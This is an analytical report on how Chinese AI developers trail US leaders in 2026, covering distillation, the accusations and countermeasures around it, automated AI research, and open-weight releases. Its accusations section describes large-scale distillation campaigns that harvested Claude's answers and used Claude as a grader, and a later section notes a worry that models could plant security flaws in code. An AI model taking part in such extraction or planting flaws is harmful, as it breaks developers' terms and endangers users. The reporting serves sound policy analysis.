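The largest student came fairly close to R1. The table doesn't fully show how their sizes compare, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in all and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The 7B student's odds of a correct answer are about a third of R1's on all three tests. Its score is nearly as high as R1's on MATH and much lower on the other two, mostly because R1 was close to the maximum score on MATH.

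A more useful comparison for a follower is with models that had no such teacher. Epoch AI finds that distillation saved several times the pre-training compute on GPQA Diamond, and hundreds of times or more on MATH. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The savings probably differ because MATH mainly requires a method, which a student model can learn from worked examples, while GPQA Diamond also requires a good deal of scientific knowledge. Models get most of their knowledge from pre-training, which uses far more text than distillation did here. DeepSeek's examples came to about 4 billion tokens, while Alibaba had pre-trained the largest Qwen2.5 model on 18 trillion, or 4,500 times as many. OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from larger ones, are also weaker at recalling facts.

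These proportions are also why a follower that uses distillation still needs chips. Training on the teacher's answers takes little compute, but someone first has to pre-train a student model good enough to learn from them.

Distillation saves less compute across a broad range of tasks than it does on MATH. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of the process, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5-mini does considerably worse on some benchmarks. Epoch AI guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation lets a follower do as much as it could with several times the compute, but probably not ten times.

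### Why reinforcement learning is still needed

A distilled model learns from its teacher's successful answers. In a long task, it will eventually make a mistake that its teacher would not have made, which puts it in a situation its examples may not cover. Reinforcement learning gives it practice at recovering, because it learns from the results of its own actions, including both failures and successes.

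Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that reasoning well in many settings usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. For a coding agent, that means building thousands of software projects with tests the agent has to pass, then paying for a very large number of attempts. R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and only the models trained on its outputs learned by imitation.

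A follower can use the leader's model to save compute even at this stage. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which supplies the scores that reinforcement learning needs. A strong model can also write the practice tasks. The follower's model still has to attempt them, on chips the follower owns or rents.

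### The accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and its ban on use in China. It said they were targeting Claude's best skills, mainly coding, tool use and reasoning through multi-step tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

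OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. Google complained of an attack that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Moonshot was accused again in July, as soon as it released Kimi K3, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*.

By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. Constantin reports that Anthropic linked 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, and the radio station WDEZ reports that the company attributed 151 million to Alibaba between May and July. The last column below assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, as Lambert suggested.

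| Developer | Anthropic's report | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Tokens at 10,000 per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | 23 million | 230 billion |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

The assumed number of tokens per exchange may be too high. But even at 1,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax would have had 13 billion tokens, over three times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1. The total DeepSeek itself collected looks too small to have mattered much, unless the grading was especially valuable or DeepSeek also collected data from other companies' models.

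Anthropic attributes the exchanges using account data that outsiders cannot inspect, and the totals measure how much text the developers collected, not how much their models improved. The models' style provides some outside evidence of distillation. Researchers who compare the words that different models overuse have suggested that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight this evidence deserves.

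The US government had been making similar accusations since April. On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gave more detail in a joint advisory. According to Caixin Global (2026), the agencies named six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu) and called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of their strategy. They also thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

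Chinese officials gave two different answers. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-owned Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry defended distillation itself as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

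The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate method when developers apply it to their own models. The dispute is about distilling other companies' models without permission. The Reuters review found that Beijing encourages distillation to get cheap AI into factories, but that government documents do not tell companies to distill American models.

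### How much distillation has helped

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in the answer. If Chinese progress comes mostly from American models, export controls look more effective than the short lag suggests, and Anthropic and the US government both want to show that they are. Chinese developers would prefer the credit to go to their own work.

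DeepSeek researchers estimated internally that distillation is equivalent to a roughly three- to sevenfold increase in effective compute, assuming 50-fold annual growth. This is the best evidence from inside a Chinese company, and it fits Epoch AI's guess of "several-fold" from public benchmarks. Both estimates are imprecise, but they come from quite different evidence. If they are about right, distillation makes up much of the gap for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute but still leaves it somewhat short. A follower with a hundredth would have to make up most of the difference in other ways.

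### Countermeasures and their effects

After its February accusations, Anthropic said it was building tools to detect distillation, sharing what it found with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training rival models.

In April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly Chinese groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to steal AI secrets, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports. The White House planned to share information with American developers and help them coordinate. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry Chinese developers much.

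The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation attacks, and Anthropic asked for a law making clear that they are illegal. In November, AsiaOne still described distillation as legal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

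The developers' own measures seem to have had more effect. OpenAI and Anthropic began policing distillation far more aggressively in September, according to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), an investor's newsletter that summarizes The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. Chinese researchers say that GPT-6 and Claude Fable models now put a kind of statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts.

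Fingerprinting a model's answers does not prevent anyone from training on them, though it might later help to prove that they did. Giving weaker answers to suspected copiers hurts them more, because their models learn from worse examples and they may not notice for some time. However, honest customers who look suspicious also get worse answers.

By late November, there were signs that the measures were working. They had helped delay Zhipu's GLM-5.5 and slowed Moonshot's work, according to a source who spoke to Reuters. But Moonshot switched to Google's and Meta's models, whose latest versions were attractive substitutes. The switch shows the main weakness of a crackdown by only some developers, which is that a follower can still learn from any developer near the frontier that lacks effective safeguards.

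The effect of the September crackdown is hard to see in finished models so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out two months later, with one of the shortest lags in Raschka's series. Moonshot may have collected its training data before the crackdown, in which case the next generation will be a better test. But the November rule on renting chips abroad will affect those models too. Constantin reports that Kimi K4 could be delayed until around mid-2027 if Moonshot loses its overseas compute, and such a delay would be weak evidence about distillation.

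### Catching up and overtaking

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." This is roughly true of a developer that only distills. Its model can combine the strengths of several teachers, and keeping only their best answers might take it slightly past each of them in some areas, but it has nobody to learn from once it reaches the frontier. The Shanghai researchers who trained on o1's answers similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Leaders can also keep their strongest models from the public, so that distillers have to learn from older ones. Copying methods has the same limit, because a follower can only copy what the leader has already found.

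But Chinese developers also do their own research, and catching up by distillation or copying puts them in a better position to use that research to get ahead. In July, Kimi K3 was already better than every other model at designing web pages.

Overtaking the leader in every area with a tenth of the compute would be much harder. The follower would need methods ten times as efficient as the leader's. Epoch AI's best guess is that software improves tenfold a year, in which case the follower's methods would have to be a year ahead. If software improves threefold a year, they would have to be about two years ahead. Distillation could make up part of the difference, but less of it as the follower approached the frontier. Epoch AI thinks followers with so little compute probably can't compete at the frontier, although it does not rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

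A follower that did get ahead this way might not stay ahead for long. If it published its method, or the leader worked it out, the leader could use it with ten times the compute. Adopting a new design for the whole model would require a full training run, perhaps three months, but a new way to train an existing model could spread in weeks, if the story about Anthropic and o1 is true.

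## Whether automated AI research makes a lead grow

AI models now do part of the research that produces their successors. If leaders gain more from this than followers do, a lead of a few months could grow even if neither side's share of the world's chips changes. Anthropic argues in *2028* that this will happen as models take over the research, because a compute advantage "compounds into algorithmic advantage". Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, also thinks a lead could grow this way. In April 2026 it called the gains from automated research so far "noticeable but not game-changing" and expected them to grow within a few years.

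### How a lead could compound

A better model speeds up its owner's research. The leader has the best model and the most chips to run copies of it, so its research moves faster than the follower's, and its next model is further ahead.

This reasoning is about the gap in capability, which can grow without any change in the lag. Suppose we measure capability in years of progress at the pace of researchers who have no help from AI. The follower starts at 0, and the leader was there six months ago. If AI doesn't help with research, both advance by one year per year and nothing changes between them. Now suppose AI does help, and

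research speed = 1 + 0.69 × capability

With this formula, each developer's speed doubles every year. The leader is always faster, so the gap in capability doubles every year too. But the lag stays at six months, because the follower goes through the same stages at the same speeds.

The lag grows if the follower gets less help than the leader does from a model of the same capability, perhaps because the follower has fewer chips to run the model on. The last row of the table assumes the follower gets half as much help, so 0.35 replaces 0.69 in the formula.

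| Effect of AI on research | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gap 0.5, lag 6 months | Gap 0.5, lag 6 months | Gap 0.5, lag 6 months |
| Same help for both | Gap 0.6, lag 6 months | Gap 1.2, lag 6 months | Gap 2.4, lag 6 months |
| Half as much help for the follower | Gap 0.6, lag 6 months | Gap 1.4, lag 7.5 months | Gap 3.8, lag 11 months |

So better models can speed up research without making the lag grow. The compounding argument also requires the follower's research to be slower than the leader's was at the same stage.

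### Whether research keeps speeding up

The example assumes that further progress doesn't get harder, but it usually does. Economists have models of growth in which research effort produces new ideas and the ideas get harder to find. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), two earlier models of AI development, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, treat software progress this way. In a simple version,

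growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^λ / *S*^β

where *S* is the efficiency of AI software, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. A higher λ means that extra effort helps more, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly.

Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. *R* then rises in proportion to *S*, and the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before, which people call an intelligence explosion. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer unless the developer adds chips. In that case, the leader slows down first because it reaches the harder ideas first, and the gap in capability shrinks.

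The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, models coding separately from research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In its model, any explosion would come mainly from better taste. Davidson and Houlden, of the research group Forethought, focus instead on how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI sometimes goes from matching the best human researchers to far surpassing them in months, and sometimes progress stalls until the developer gets more compute.

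These models are better at showing what the answer depends on than at giving it. The AI Futures Project says that some of its inputs are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing just one of the model's 33 inputs can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

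### Experiment compute as a bottleneck

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, whether they are people or AI. A developer with a million AI researchers and no spare chips would have a very long queue of untested ideas. To allow for this, we can split research effort into labor *L* and experiment compute *C*:

*R* = *L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*)

The smaller *a* is, the less extra labor helps. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that if a developer had 1,000 times as much research talent, all of it as good as the best human researchers, but no extra compute, progress would speed up only 25-fold. If speed is proportional to *R*, *a* is about 0.47. An explosion on a fixed stock of chips then requires λ to be more than twice β.

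*Why America Wins* supports its estimate by citing OpenAI's spending, which is six times as high on compute as on labor. But that ratio seems to imply a much tighter bottleneck. In this kind of model, a company that spends well divides its budget between compute and labor in proportion to their exponents, so *a* would be one seventh and 1,000 times the talent would speed up progress less than threefold. Excluding the roughly half of OpenAI's compute that serves users raises the speed-up to nearly sixfold, still far below 25.

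One way around the bottleneck is better research taste, which gets more out of each experiment. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks developers with vast amounts of AI labor could also switch to research that needs fewer experiments. But training time slows progress, because many improvements only help once a developer has trained a new model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added this delay to their model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

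A compute bottleneck slows the leader down but does not help the follower catch up. While people do the research, a leader with ten times the follower's chips and an equally good staff has about 3.4 times the follower's research effort, if *a* is 0.47. Once AI does the research, the leader can run ten times as many researchers and experiments, so it has ten times the effort. This is the strongest argument that automation makes a compute lead more valuable, and it holds whether labor or compute is scarcer.

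### Measured speed-ups

Most of the evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from Anthropic. In an internal survey in April 2026, its employees estimated on average that AI made their coding four times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. People tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. A METR study measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times for AI research labor as a whole.

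None of these figures measures how fast models improve. Someone who writes code four times as fast may spend the time saved waiting for an experiment to finish. The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide, because some of that code is for tasks nobody would otherwise have bothered to do.

Models also do well on research tasks that last several days. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. However, the project had a score to improve, and much of a lab's work is deciding which problems are worth measuring progress on.

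The best evidence on overall speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark results, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

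Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

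METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

Four fifths of a 90% increase is about 70%, so AI alone would make progress 1.7 times as fast. With experiment compute fixed and *a* at 0.47, a developer would need about three times as much research labor to get that speedup.

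The result surprised even forecasters who expected rapid progress. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead thought AI was advancing at 70–90% of the pace in Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own research. Their most aggressive model-based forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now put that speed-up five months ahead of the scenario, and they expect AI to make human researchers unnecessary in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. METR's assessment was the main reason for the change, so the new forecast depends heavily on one company's data.

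Outsiders can't check much of that data, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, according to IFP. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, so it had a commercial interest in how fast it appeared to be moving. Its filing said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

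The main thing missing for judging the size of the lead is a similar assessment of a follower, but the lags give some indirect evidence. If Anthropic's pace had doubled in October 2025 while followers kept their old pace, a follower 3.5 months behind would have been nearly eight months behind a year later. Yet Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind in December 2026. Followers have probably sped up too, or distillation has made up the difference. Anthropic's acceleration may also be smaller than METR thinks, or may show mainly in unreleased models.

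### Keeping models and methods inside

If the leader sells access to its best model, a follower may be able to use it for research instead of its own. The leader's remaining advantage is then that it can run more copies. If the leader keeps the model to itself, the follower has to use a weaker one. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can use.

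But a company that holds a model back gives up revenue that could help pay for chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A company that stopped selling its best models would also risk losing customers and investors to one that didn't. It could compromise by using each new model internally for a few months before releasing it.

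Methods are harder to keep inside a company. *Why America Wins* argues that leaks between developers keep all the big companies within about a year of each other. Secrecy strict enough to stop the leaks would also slow the leader down. For example, many researchers would quit if their company moved them to a military base and took away their phones.

Leaks limit how long the lag can get. If a follower learns about each new method after four months and needs three more to train a model with it, its methods are about seven months behind, however fast the leader moves. But if the leader moves twice as fast as before, that lag equals 14 months of progress at the old pace.

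Anthropic evidently thinks its methods are worth protecting. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Automation might make secrets easier to keep, because fewer people would need to know them and a rival would have fewer people to hire. Theft would still be possible, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that replaces human researchers, and maybe the model's weights too. Stealing the weights would eliminate the lag at first, but the lag would return if the thief had fewer chips to run the model on.

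### "Why America Wins" and the case for concentration

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. Yet in *AI 2027*, China trails by only three to six months. *Why America Wins* explains that progress depends on how much compute a single project has, and that both countries divide their chips among many companies. In the scenario, China starts to concentrate its chips in 2026 and puts 10% of the world's compute, two thirds of its own share, into one national project. The United States does not concentrate its chips, and its leading company has 15–20% of the world's compute.

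The formula for turning a compute ratio into a lag shows how much difference this makes. The table assumes that effective compute grows 50-fold a year:

| Comparison | Shares of world compute | Ratio | Lag from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 75% and 15% | 5 | 5 months |
| Google and DeepSeek before concentration | 15% and 1% | 15 | 8 months |
| Leading US company and a single Chinese project | 15–20% and 10% | 1.5–2 | 1–2 months |

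The scenario's three to six months is longer than the last row implies. The difference could reflect better American methods and the time China would need to gather its chips.

In *AI 2027*, even a short lag puts China at a serious disadvantage. By mid-2027, the leading American developer has automated most of its research and is making progress ten times as fast as before. Three to six months at that speed equals two and a half to five years at the old one. China steals algorithms and finished models but never quite catches up. The AI Futures Project concludes that enforcing chip controls could decide whether America's lead shrinks to almost nothing by 2030 or lasts until 2035 and beyond. It says it would prefer an international agreement to a race. It also accepts that China will be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion comes in the 2030s, after China has built up its own chip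 industry.

*Why America Wins* is less convincing about talent. It says that even two to four times as much research talent would barely help China against America's compute. But with *a* at 0.47, four times the talent gives 1.9 times the research effort, and five times the compute gives about 2.4 times. While people still do most of the research, a talent advantage that large would offset most of the American lead. The group doubts that China has such an advantage, since the United States attracts researchers from all over the world. The paper's argument is much stronger once AI does the research, because chips then supply the talent too.

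Concentrating the chips would also be harder than it looks from the percentages. The Chinese government would have to take them from companies that compete with one another and need them to serve customers. Some of the chips are smuggled, some are in other countries, and the Chinese-made ones run different software. The American leaders' share of the world's compute is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI already used 10–15% of the working total at the end of 2025. If one American company reached 40%, it would again have four times the compute of a Chinese project with 10%.

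In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published an update comparing these predictions with events. They wrote that China did not seem to have merged its AI projects or made acquiring compute a high priority, both of which they had expected by then. They still thought "about six months behind" was basically right and 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute. Epoch AI's index suggested a lag of four months, but they suspected this was too short because no Chinese model seemed to match Mythos Preview four months after its release. Their November update moved their forecast for the automation of research forward to 2027, which by their own reasoning favors the United States.

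China's lag was therefore about as long as predicted, even though China had not concentrated its chips, which was supposed to keep the lag short. Distillation and copying probably helped keep it short instead. China could still concentrate its chips, and two thirds of its compute at the end of 2025 would have been about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as OpenAI had.

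## Why followers release open weights and what that does to a lead

A leader can protect its advantage by keeping its best model inside the company, but most of the Chinese developers trailing it release the weights of their best models. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K3 on chips that are scarce in China, then let anyone download the model. Their reasons are mostly commercial, and are strongest for a developer with a good model but few chips and few customers.

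### What a follower gains by giving its model away

Moonshot had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3, but once the weights are public, cloud companies can run the model on their own chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Scientific American that open release lets a developer "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Chan thinks US export controls make open release more attractive but do not fully explain it. The November 2026 rule on remote access may strengthen the incentive, because it restricts computing power provided to Chinese companies but does not obviously cover an American host that runs a downloaded Kimi model for American customers.

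Open weights also let Chinese developers reach customers who would never send their data to China. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. The company told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). Alibaba could hardly have won that business if Qwen had been available only through servers in China.

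Outsiders may also improve the model. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. It is less clear how much of this work reaches the original developer. Kimi K3's license, for example, does not require anyone to share their changes, so Moonshot benefits only from what others choose to publish.

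A strong open model can make an unknown company famous, which helps it hire and raise money. DeepSeek, little known before it released R1, completed a $7.4 billion fundraising round in July 2026. Investors presumably cared more about the quality of its models than their openness, but the openness let anyone test that quality.

Low prices hurt a leader more than a follower, because the leader has more revenue to lose. Some developers also earn their money from other products. Alibaba rents out cloud computing and Xiaomi sells phones, and cheap models could make both more attractive. There is little evidence that Chinese developers publish weights to damage OpenAI or Anthropic, but the effect on prices does not depend on their intent.

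The Chinese government encourages developers to release open weights. In July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at an AI conference in Shanghai. Official support probably makes it easier to publish weights, but it isn't an order, since some Chinese developers keep strong models closed.

### What Moonshot released

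Moonshot first sold access to Kimi K3 through its own service and published the weights 11 days later, on July 27. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. The files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model takes at least 20 of them, not counting the memory needed for users' text.

One investment officer told MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that "anyone, anywhere" could download the model and build on it for free. For large companies, that is not quite true. The license that Moonshot AI published with the weights has two main conditions:

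- A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. This counts all their revenue, so it covers every big cloud company.
- A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

Neither condition applies to a company that uses the model only internally. Moonshot's license for Kimi K2, a year earlier, had only the second condition. The new license lets Moonshot bargain for a share of what large hosts earn. This addresses the main drawback of open release, which is that other companies can sell the model without paying its developer.

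Seven companies were offering Kimi K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on the day the weights came out. Most charged the same prices as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Hosts of an open model would normally undercut one another. Their agreements with Moonshot may have discouraged price cuts, or a model this large may have been too expensive to run for them to charge less.

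### How markets reacted

On July 17, shares in Moonshot's Chinese rivals fell far more than shares in American technology companies. Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout* (2026) reports that Zhipu AI fell 28% and MiniMax 16%, while the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, fell 1.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic had the most to lose, but neither had listed shares, so there were no share prices to show how investors thought the two companies would be affected.

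Kimi K3 was also only one cause of the American losses. In *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing*, Choe (2026) points to disappointing results from companies such as Netflix and to the war with Iran, and notes that chip shares had been under pressure for weeks. Investors also worried that cheap models would reduce demand for chips, though this seems mistaken for a model that takes 20 H100s to hold in memory. The more serious worry, as The Next Web describes it, was that roughly $700 billion of AI spending by the big cloud companies might not pay off if capable AI becomes free.

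The falls in China had a more direct explanation. Moonshot charged more than its domestic competitors and still attracted more customers than it could serve. The Standard's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 debut seen as AI's next DeepSeek Moment* (2026) puts Moonshot's blended price at $2.30 per million tokens, compared with $0.90 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Goldman Sachs thought investors doubted that any Chinese developer could stay ahead of the others for long. Open release may therefore threaten other followers at least as much as the leader, since followers sell to the same price-conscious customers.

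### How Washington reacted

The US government had been considering action against Chinese developers before Kimi K3. In June 2026 it held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, even though an interagency panel had approved the listings. It wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

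Kimi K3 revived the idea of stricter limits on Chinese models. Four days after the announcement, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models, a step that could "lock in dominance by OpenAI and Anthropic". Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that the Commerce Department also began a formal investigation into whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms were getting advanced American chips.

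Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, then signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated banning them. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. OpenAI's positions are compatible, because the letter defended open weights in general and the restrictions would have applied only to Chinese models. Both also suited its business. Nvidia had its own reason to sign, because open models run largely on its chips.

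After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. By mid-November it had not restricted Chinese models. Officials were discussing a milder measure that would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI. The rule on remote access came a day after Reuters reported these discussions. Washington has so far restricted chips but not models.

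A ban would be hard to enforce against people who already have the weights, but it could still be effective against a model as large as Kimi K3. Chris McGuire, who favors a ban, described how it would work in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026). The government would stop American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models and prohibit anyone in the world from running them on American AI chips, but it would not prosecute individuals for downloading the files. In late July, McGuire predicted a ban of some kind within a year. His main worry is that Chinese models could put security flaws into the code they write for American companies, and that nobody can rule this out by inspecting the weights.

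### Lower prices for everything but the newest capabilities

When only one developer offers a capability, it can charge what the capability is worth to customers. Once an open model offers the same thing, anyone with chips can sell it, and competition pushes the price toward the cost of running the model. The leader can then charge a premium only for what open models cannot yet do.

| Model | Weights | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
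|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | $3 | $15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Open | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $2 | $10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 | $20 |

*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives the October prices. Moonshot charged a third less for Kimi K3.1 Pro than it had three months earlier for Kimi K3, a weaker model, and OpenAI was selling one of its models at the same price as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index that Willison cites, and it cost twice as much. We would expect roughly this pattern if customers pay extra mainly for the newest capabilities. But chips and software were also getting cheaper, so open models are not the only reason prices fell.

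Prices per token can make an open model look cheaper than it is. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8. That discount disappears if Kimi uses two thirds more tokens to do the same job, and scaling01 found that it reasons less efficiently than its American rivals. McGuire also points out that Moonshot charged more for input than OpenAI and Anthropic did for some versions of their flagship models.

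Smaller open models are much cheaper even per task. Artificial Analysis found that a standard task cost 2 cents on DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $2.75 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This compares a budget model with one of the most expensive on sale, which makes sense for routine work that either can do. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, told Axios that using a frontier model for everyday work was like "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". Mozilla campaigns for open models, and Krikorian has described its report on them as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

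### Downloads, tokens and paid use

Chinese open models look dominant or marginal depending on what one counts.

Followers' open models look strongest when measured by downloads and derivative models. In March 2026, the USCC counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. No other model family had as many. But one person can make a derivative in an afternoon, and many derivatives probably have no users. Download counts don't measure use either, because a cloud company may download a model once and serve a million people with it, and a hobbyist may download ten models without running any of them for long.

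Tokens processed are a better measure of use. In mid-July 2026, Chinese open-weight models took the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly tokens. Xiaomi accounted for almost a fifth of the site's tokens within a year of releasing its first models (Gul 2026, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*). But OpenRouter's customers are developers who have chosen a service that makes it easy to compare and switch models. Its figures exclude use through direct contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic and through the ChatGPT app.

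Easy switching also makes a high ranking less valuable, because users who come for a good price can leave when they find a better one. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June, and the model was in OpenRouter's top three by the end of the month. By mid-July, Meituan had dropped out of the top five.

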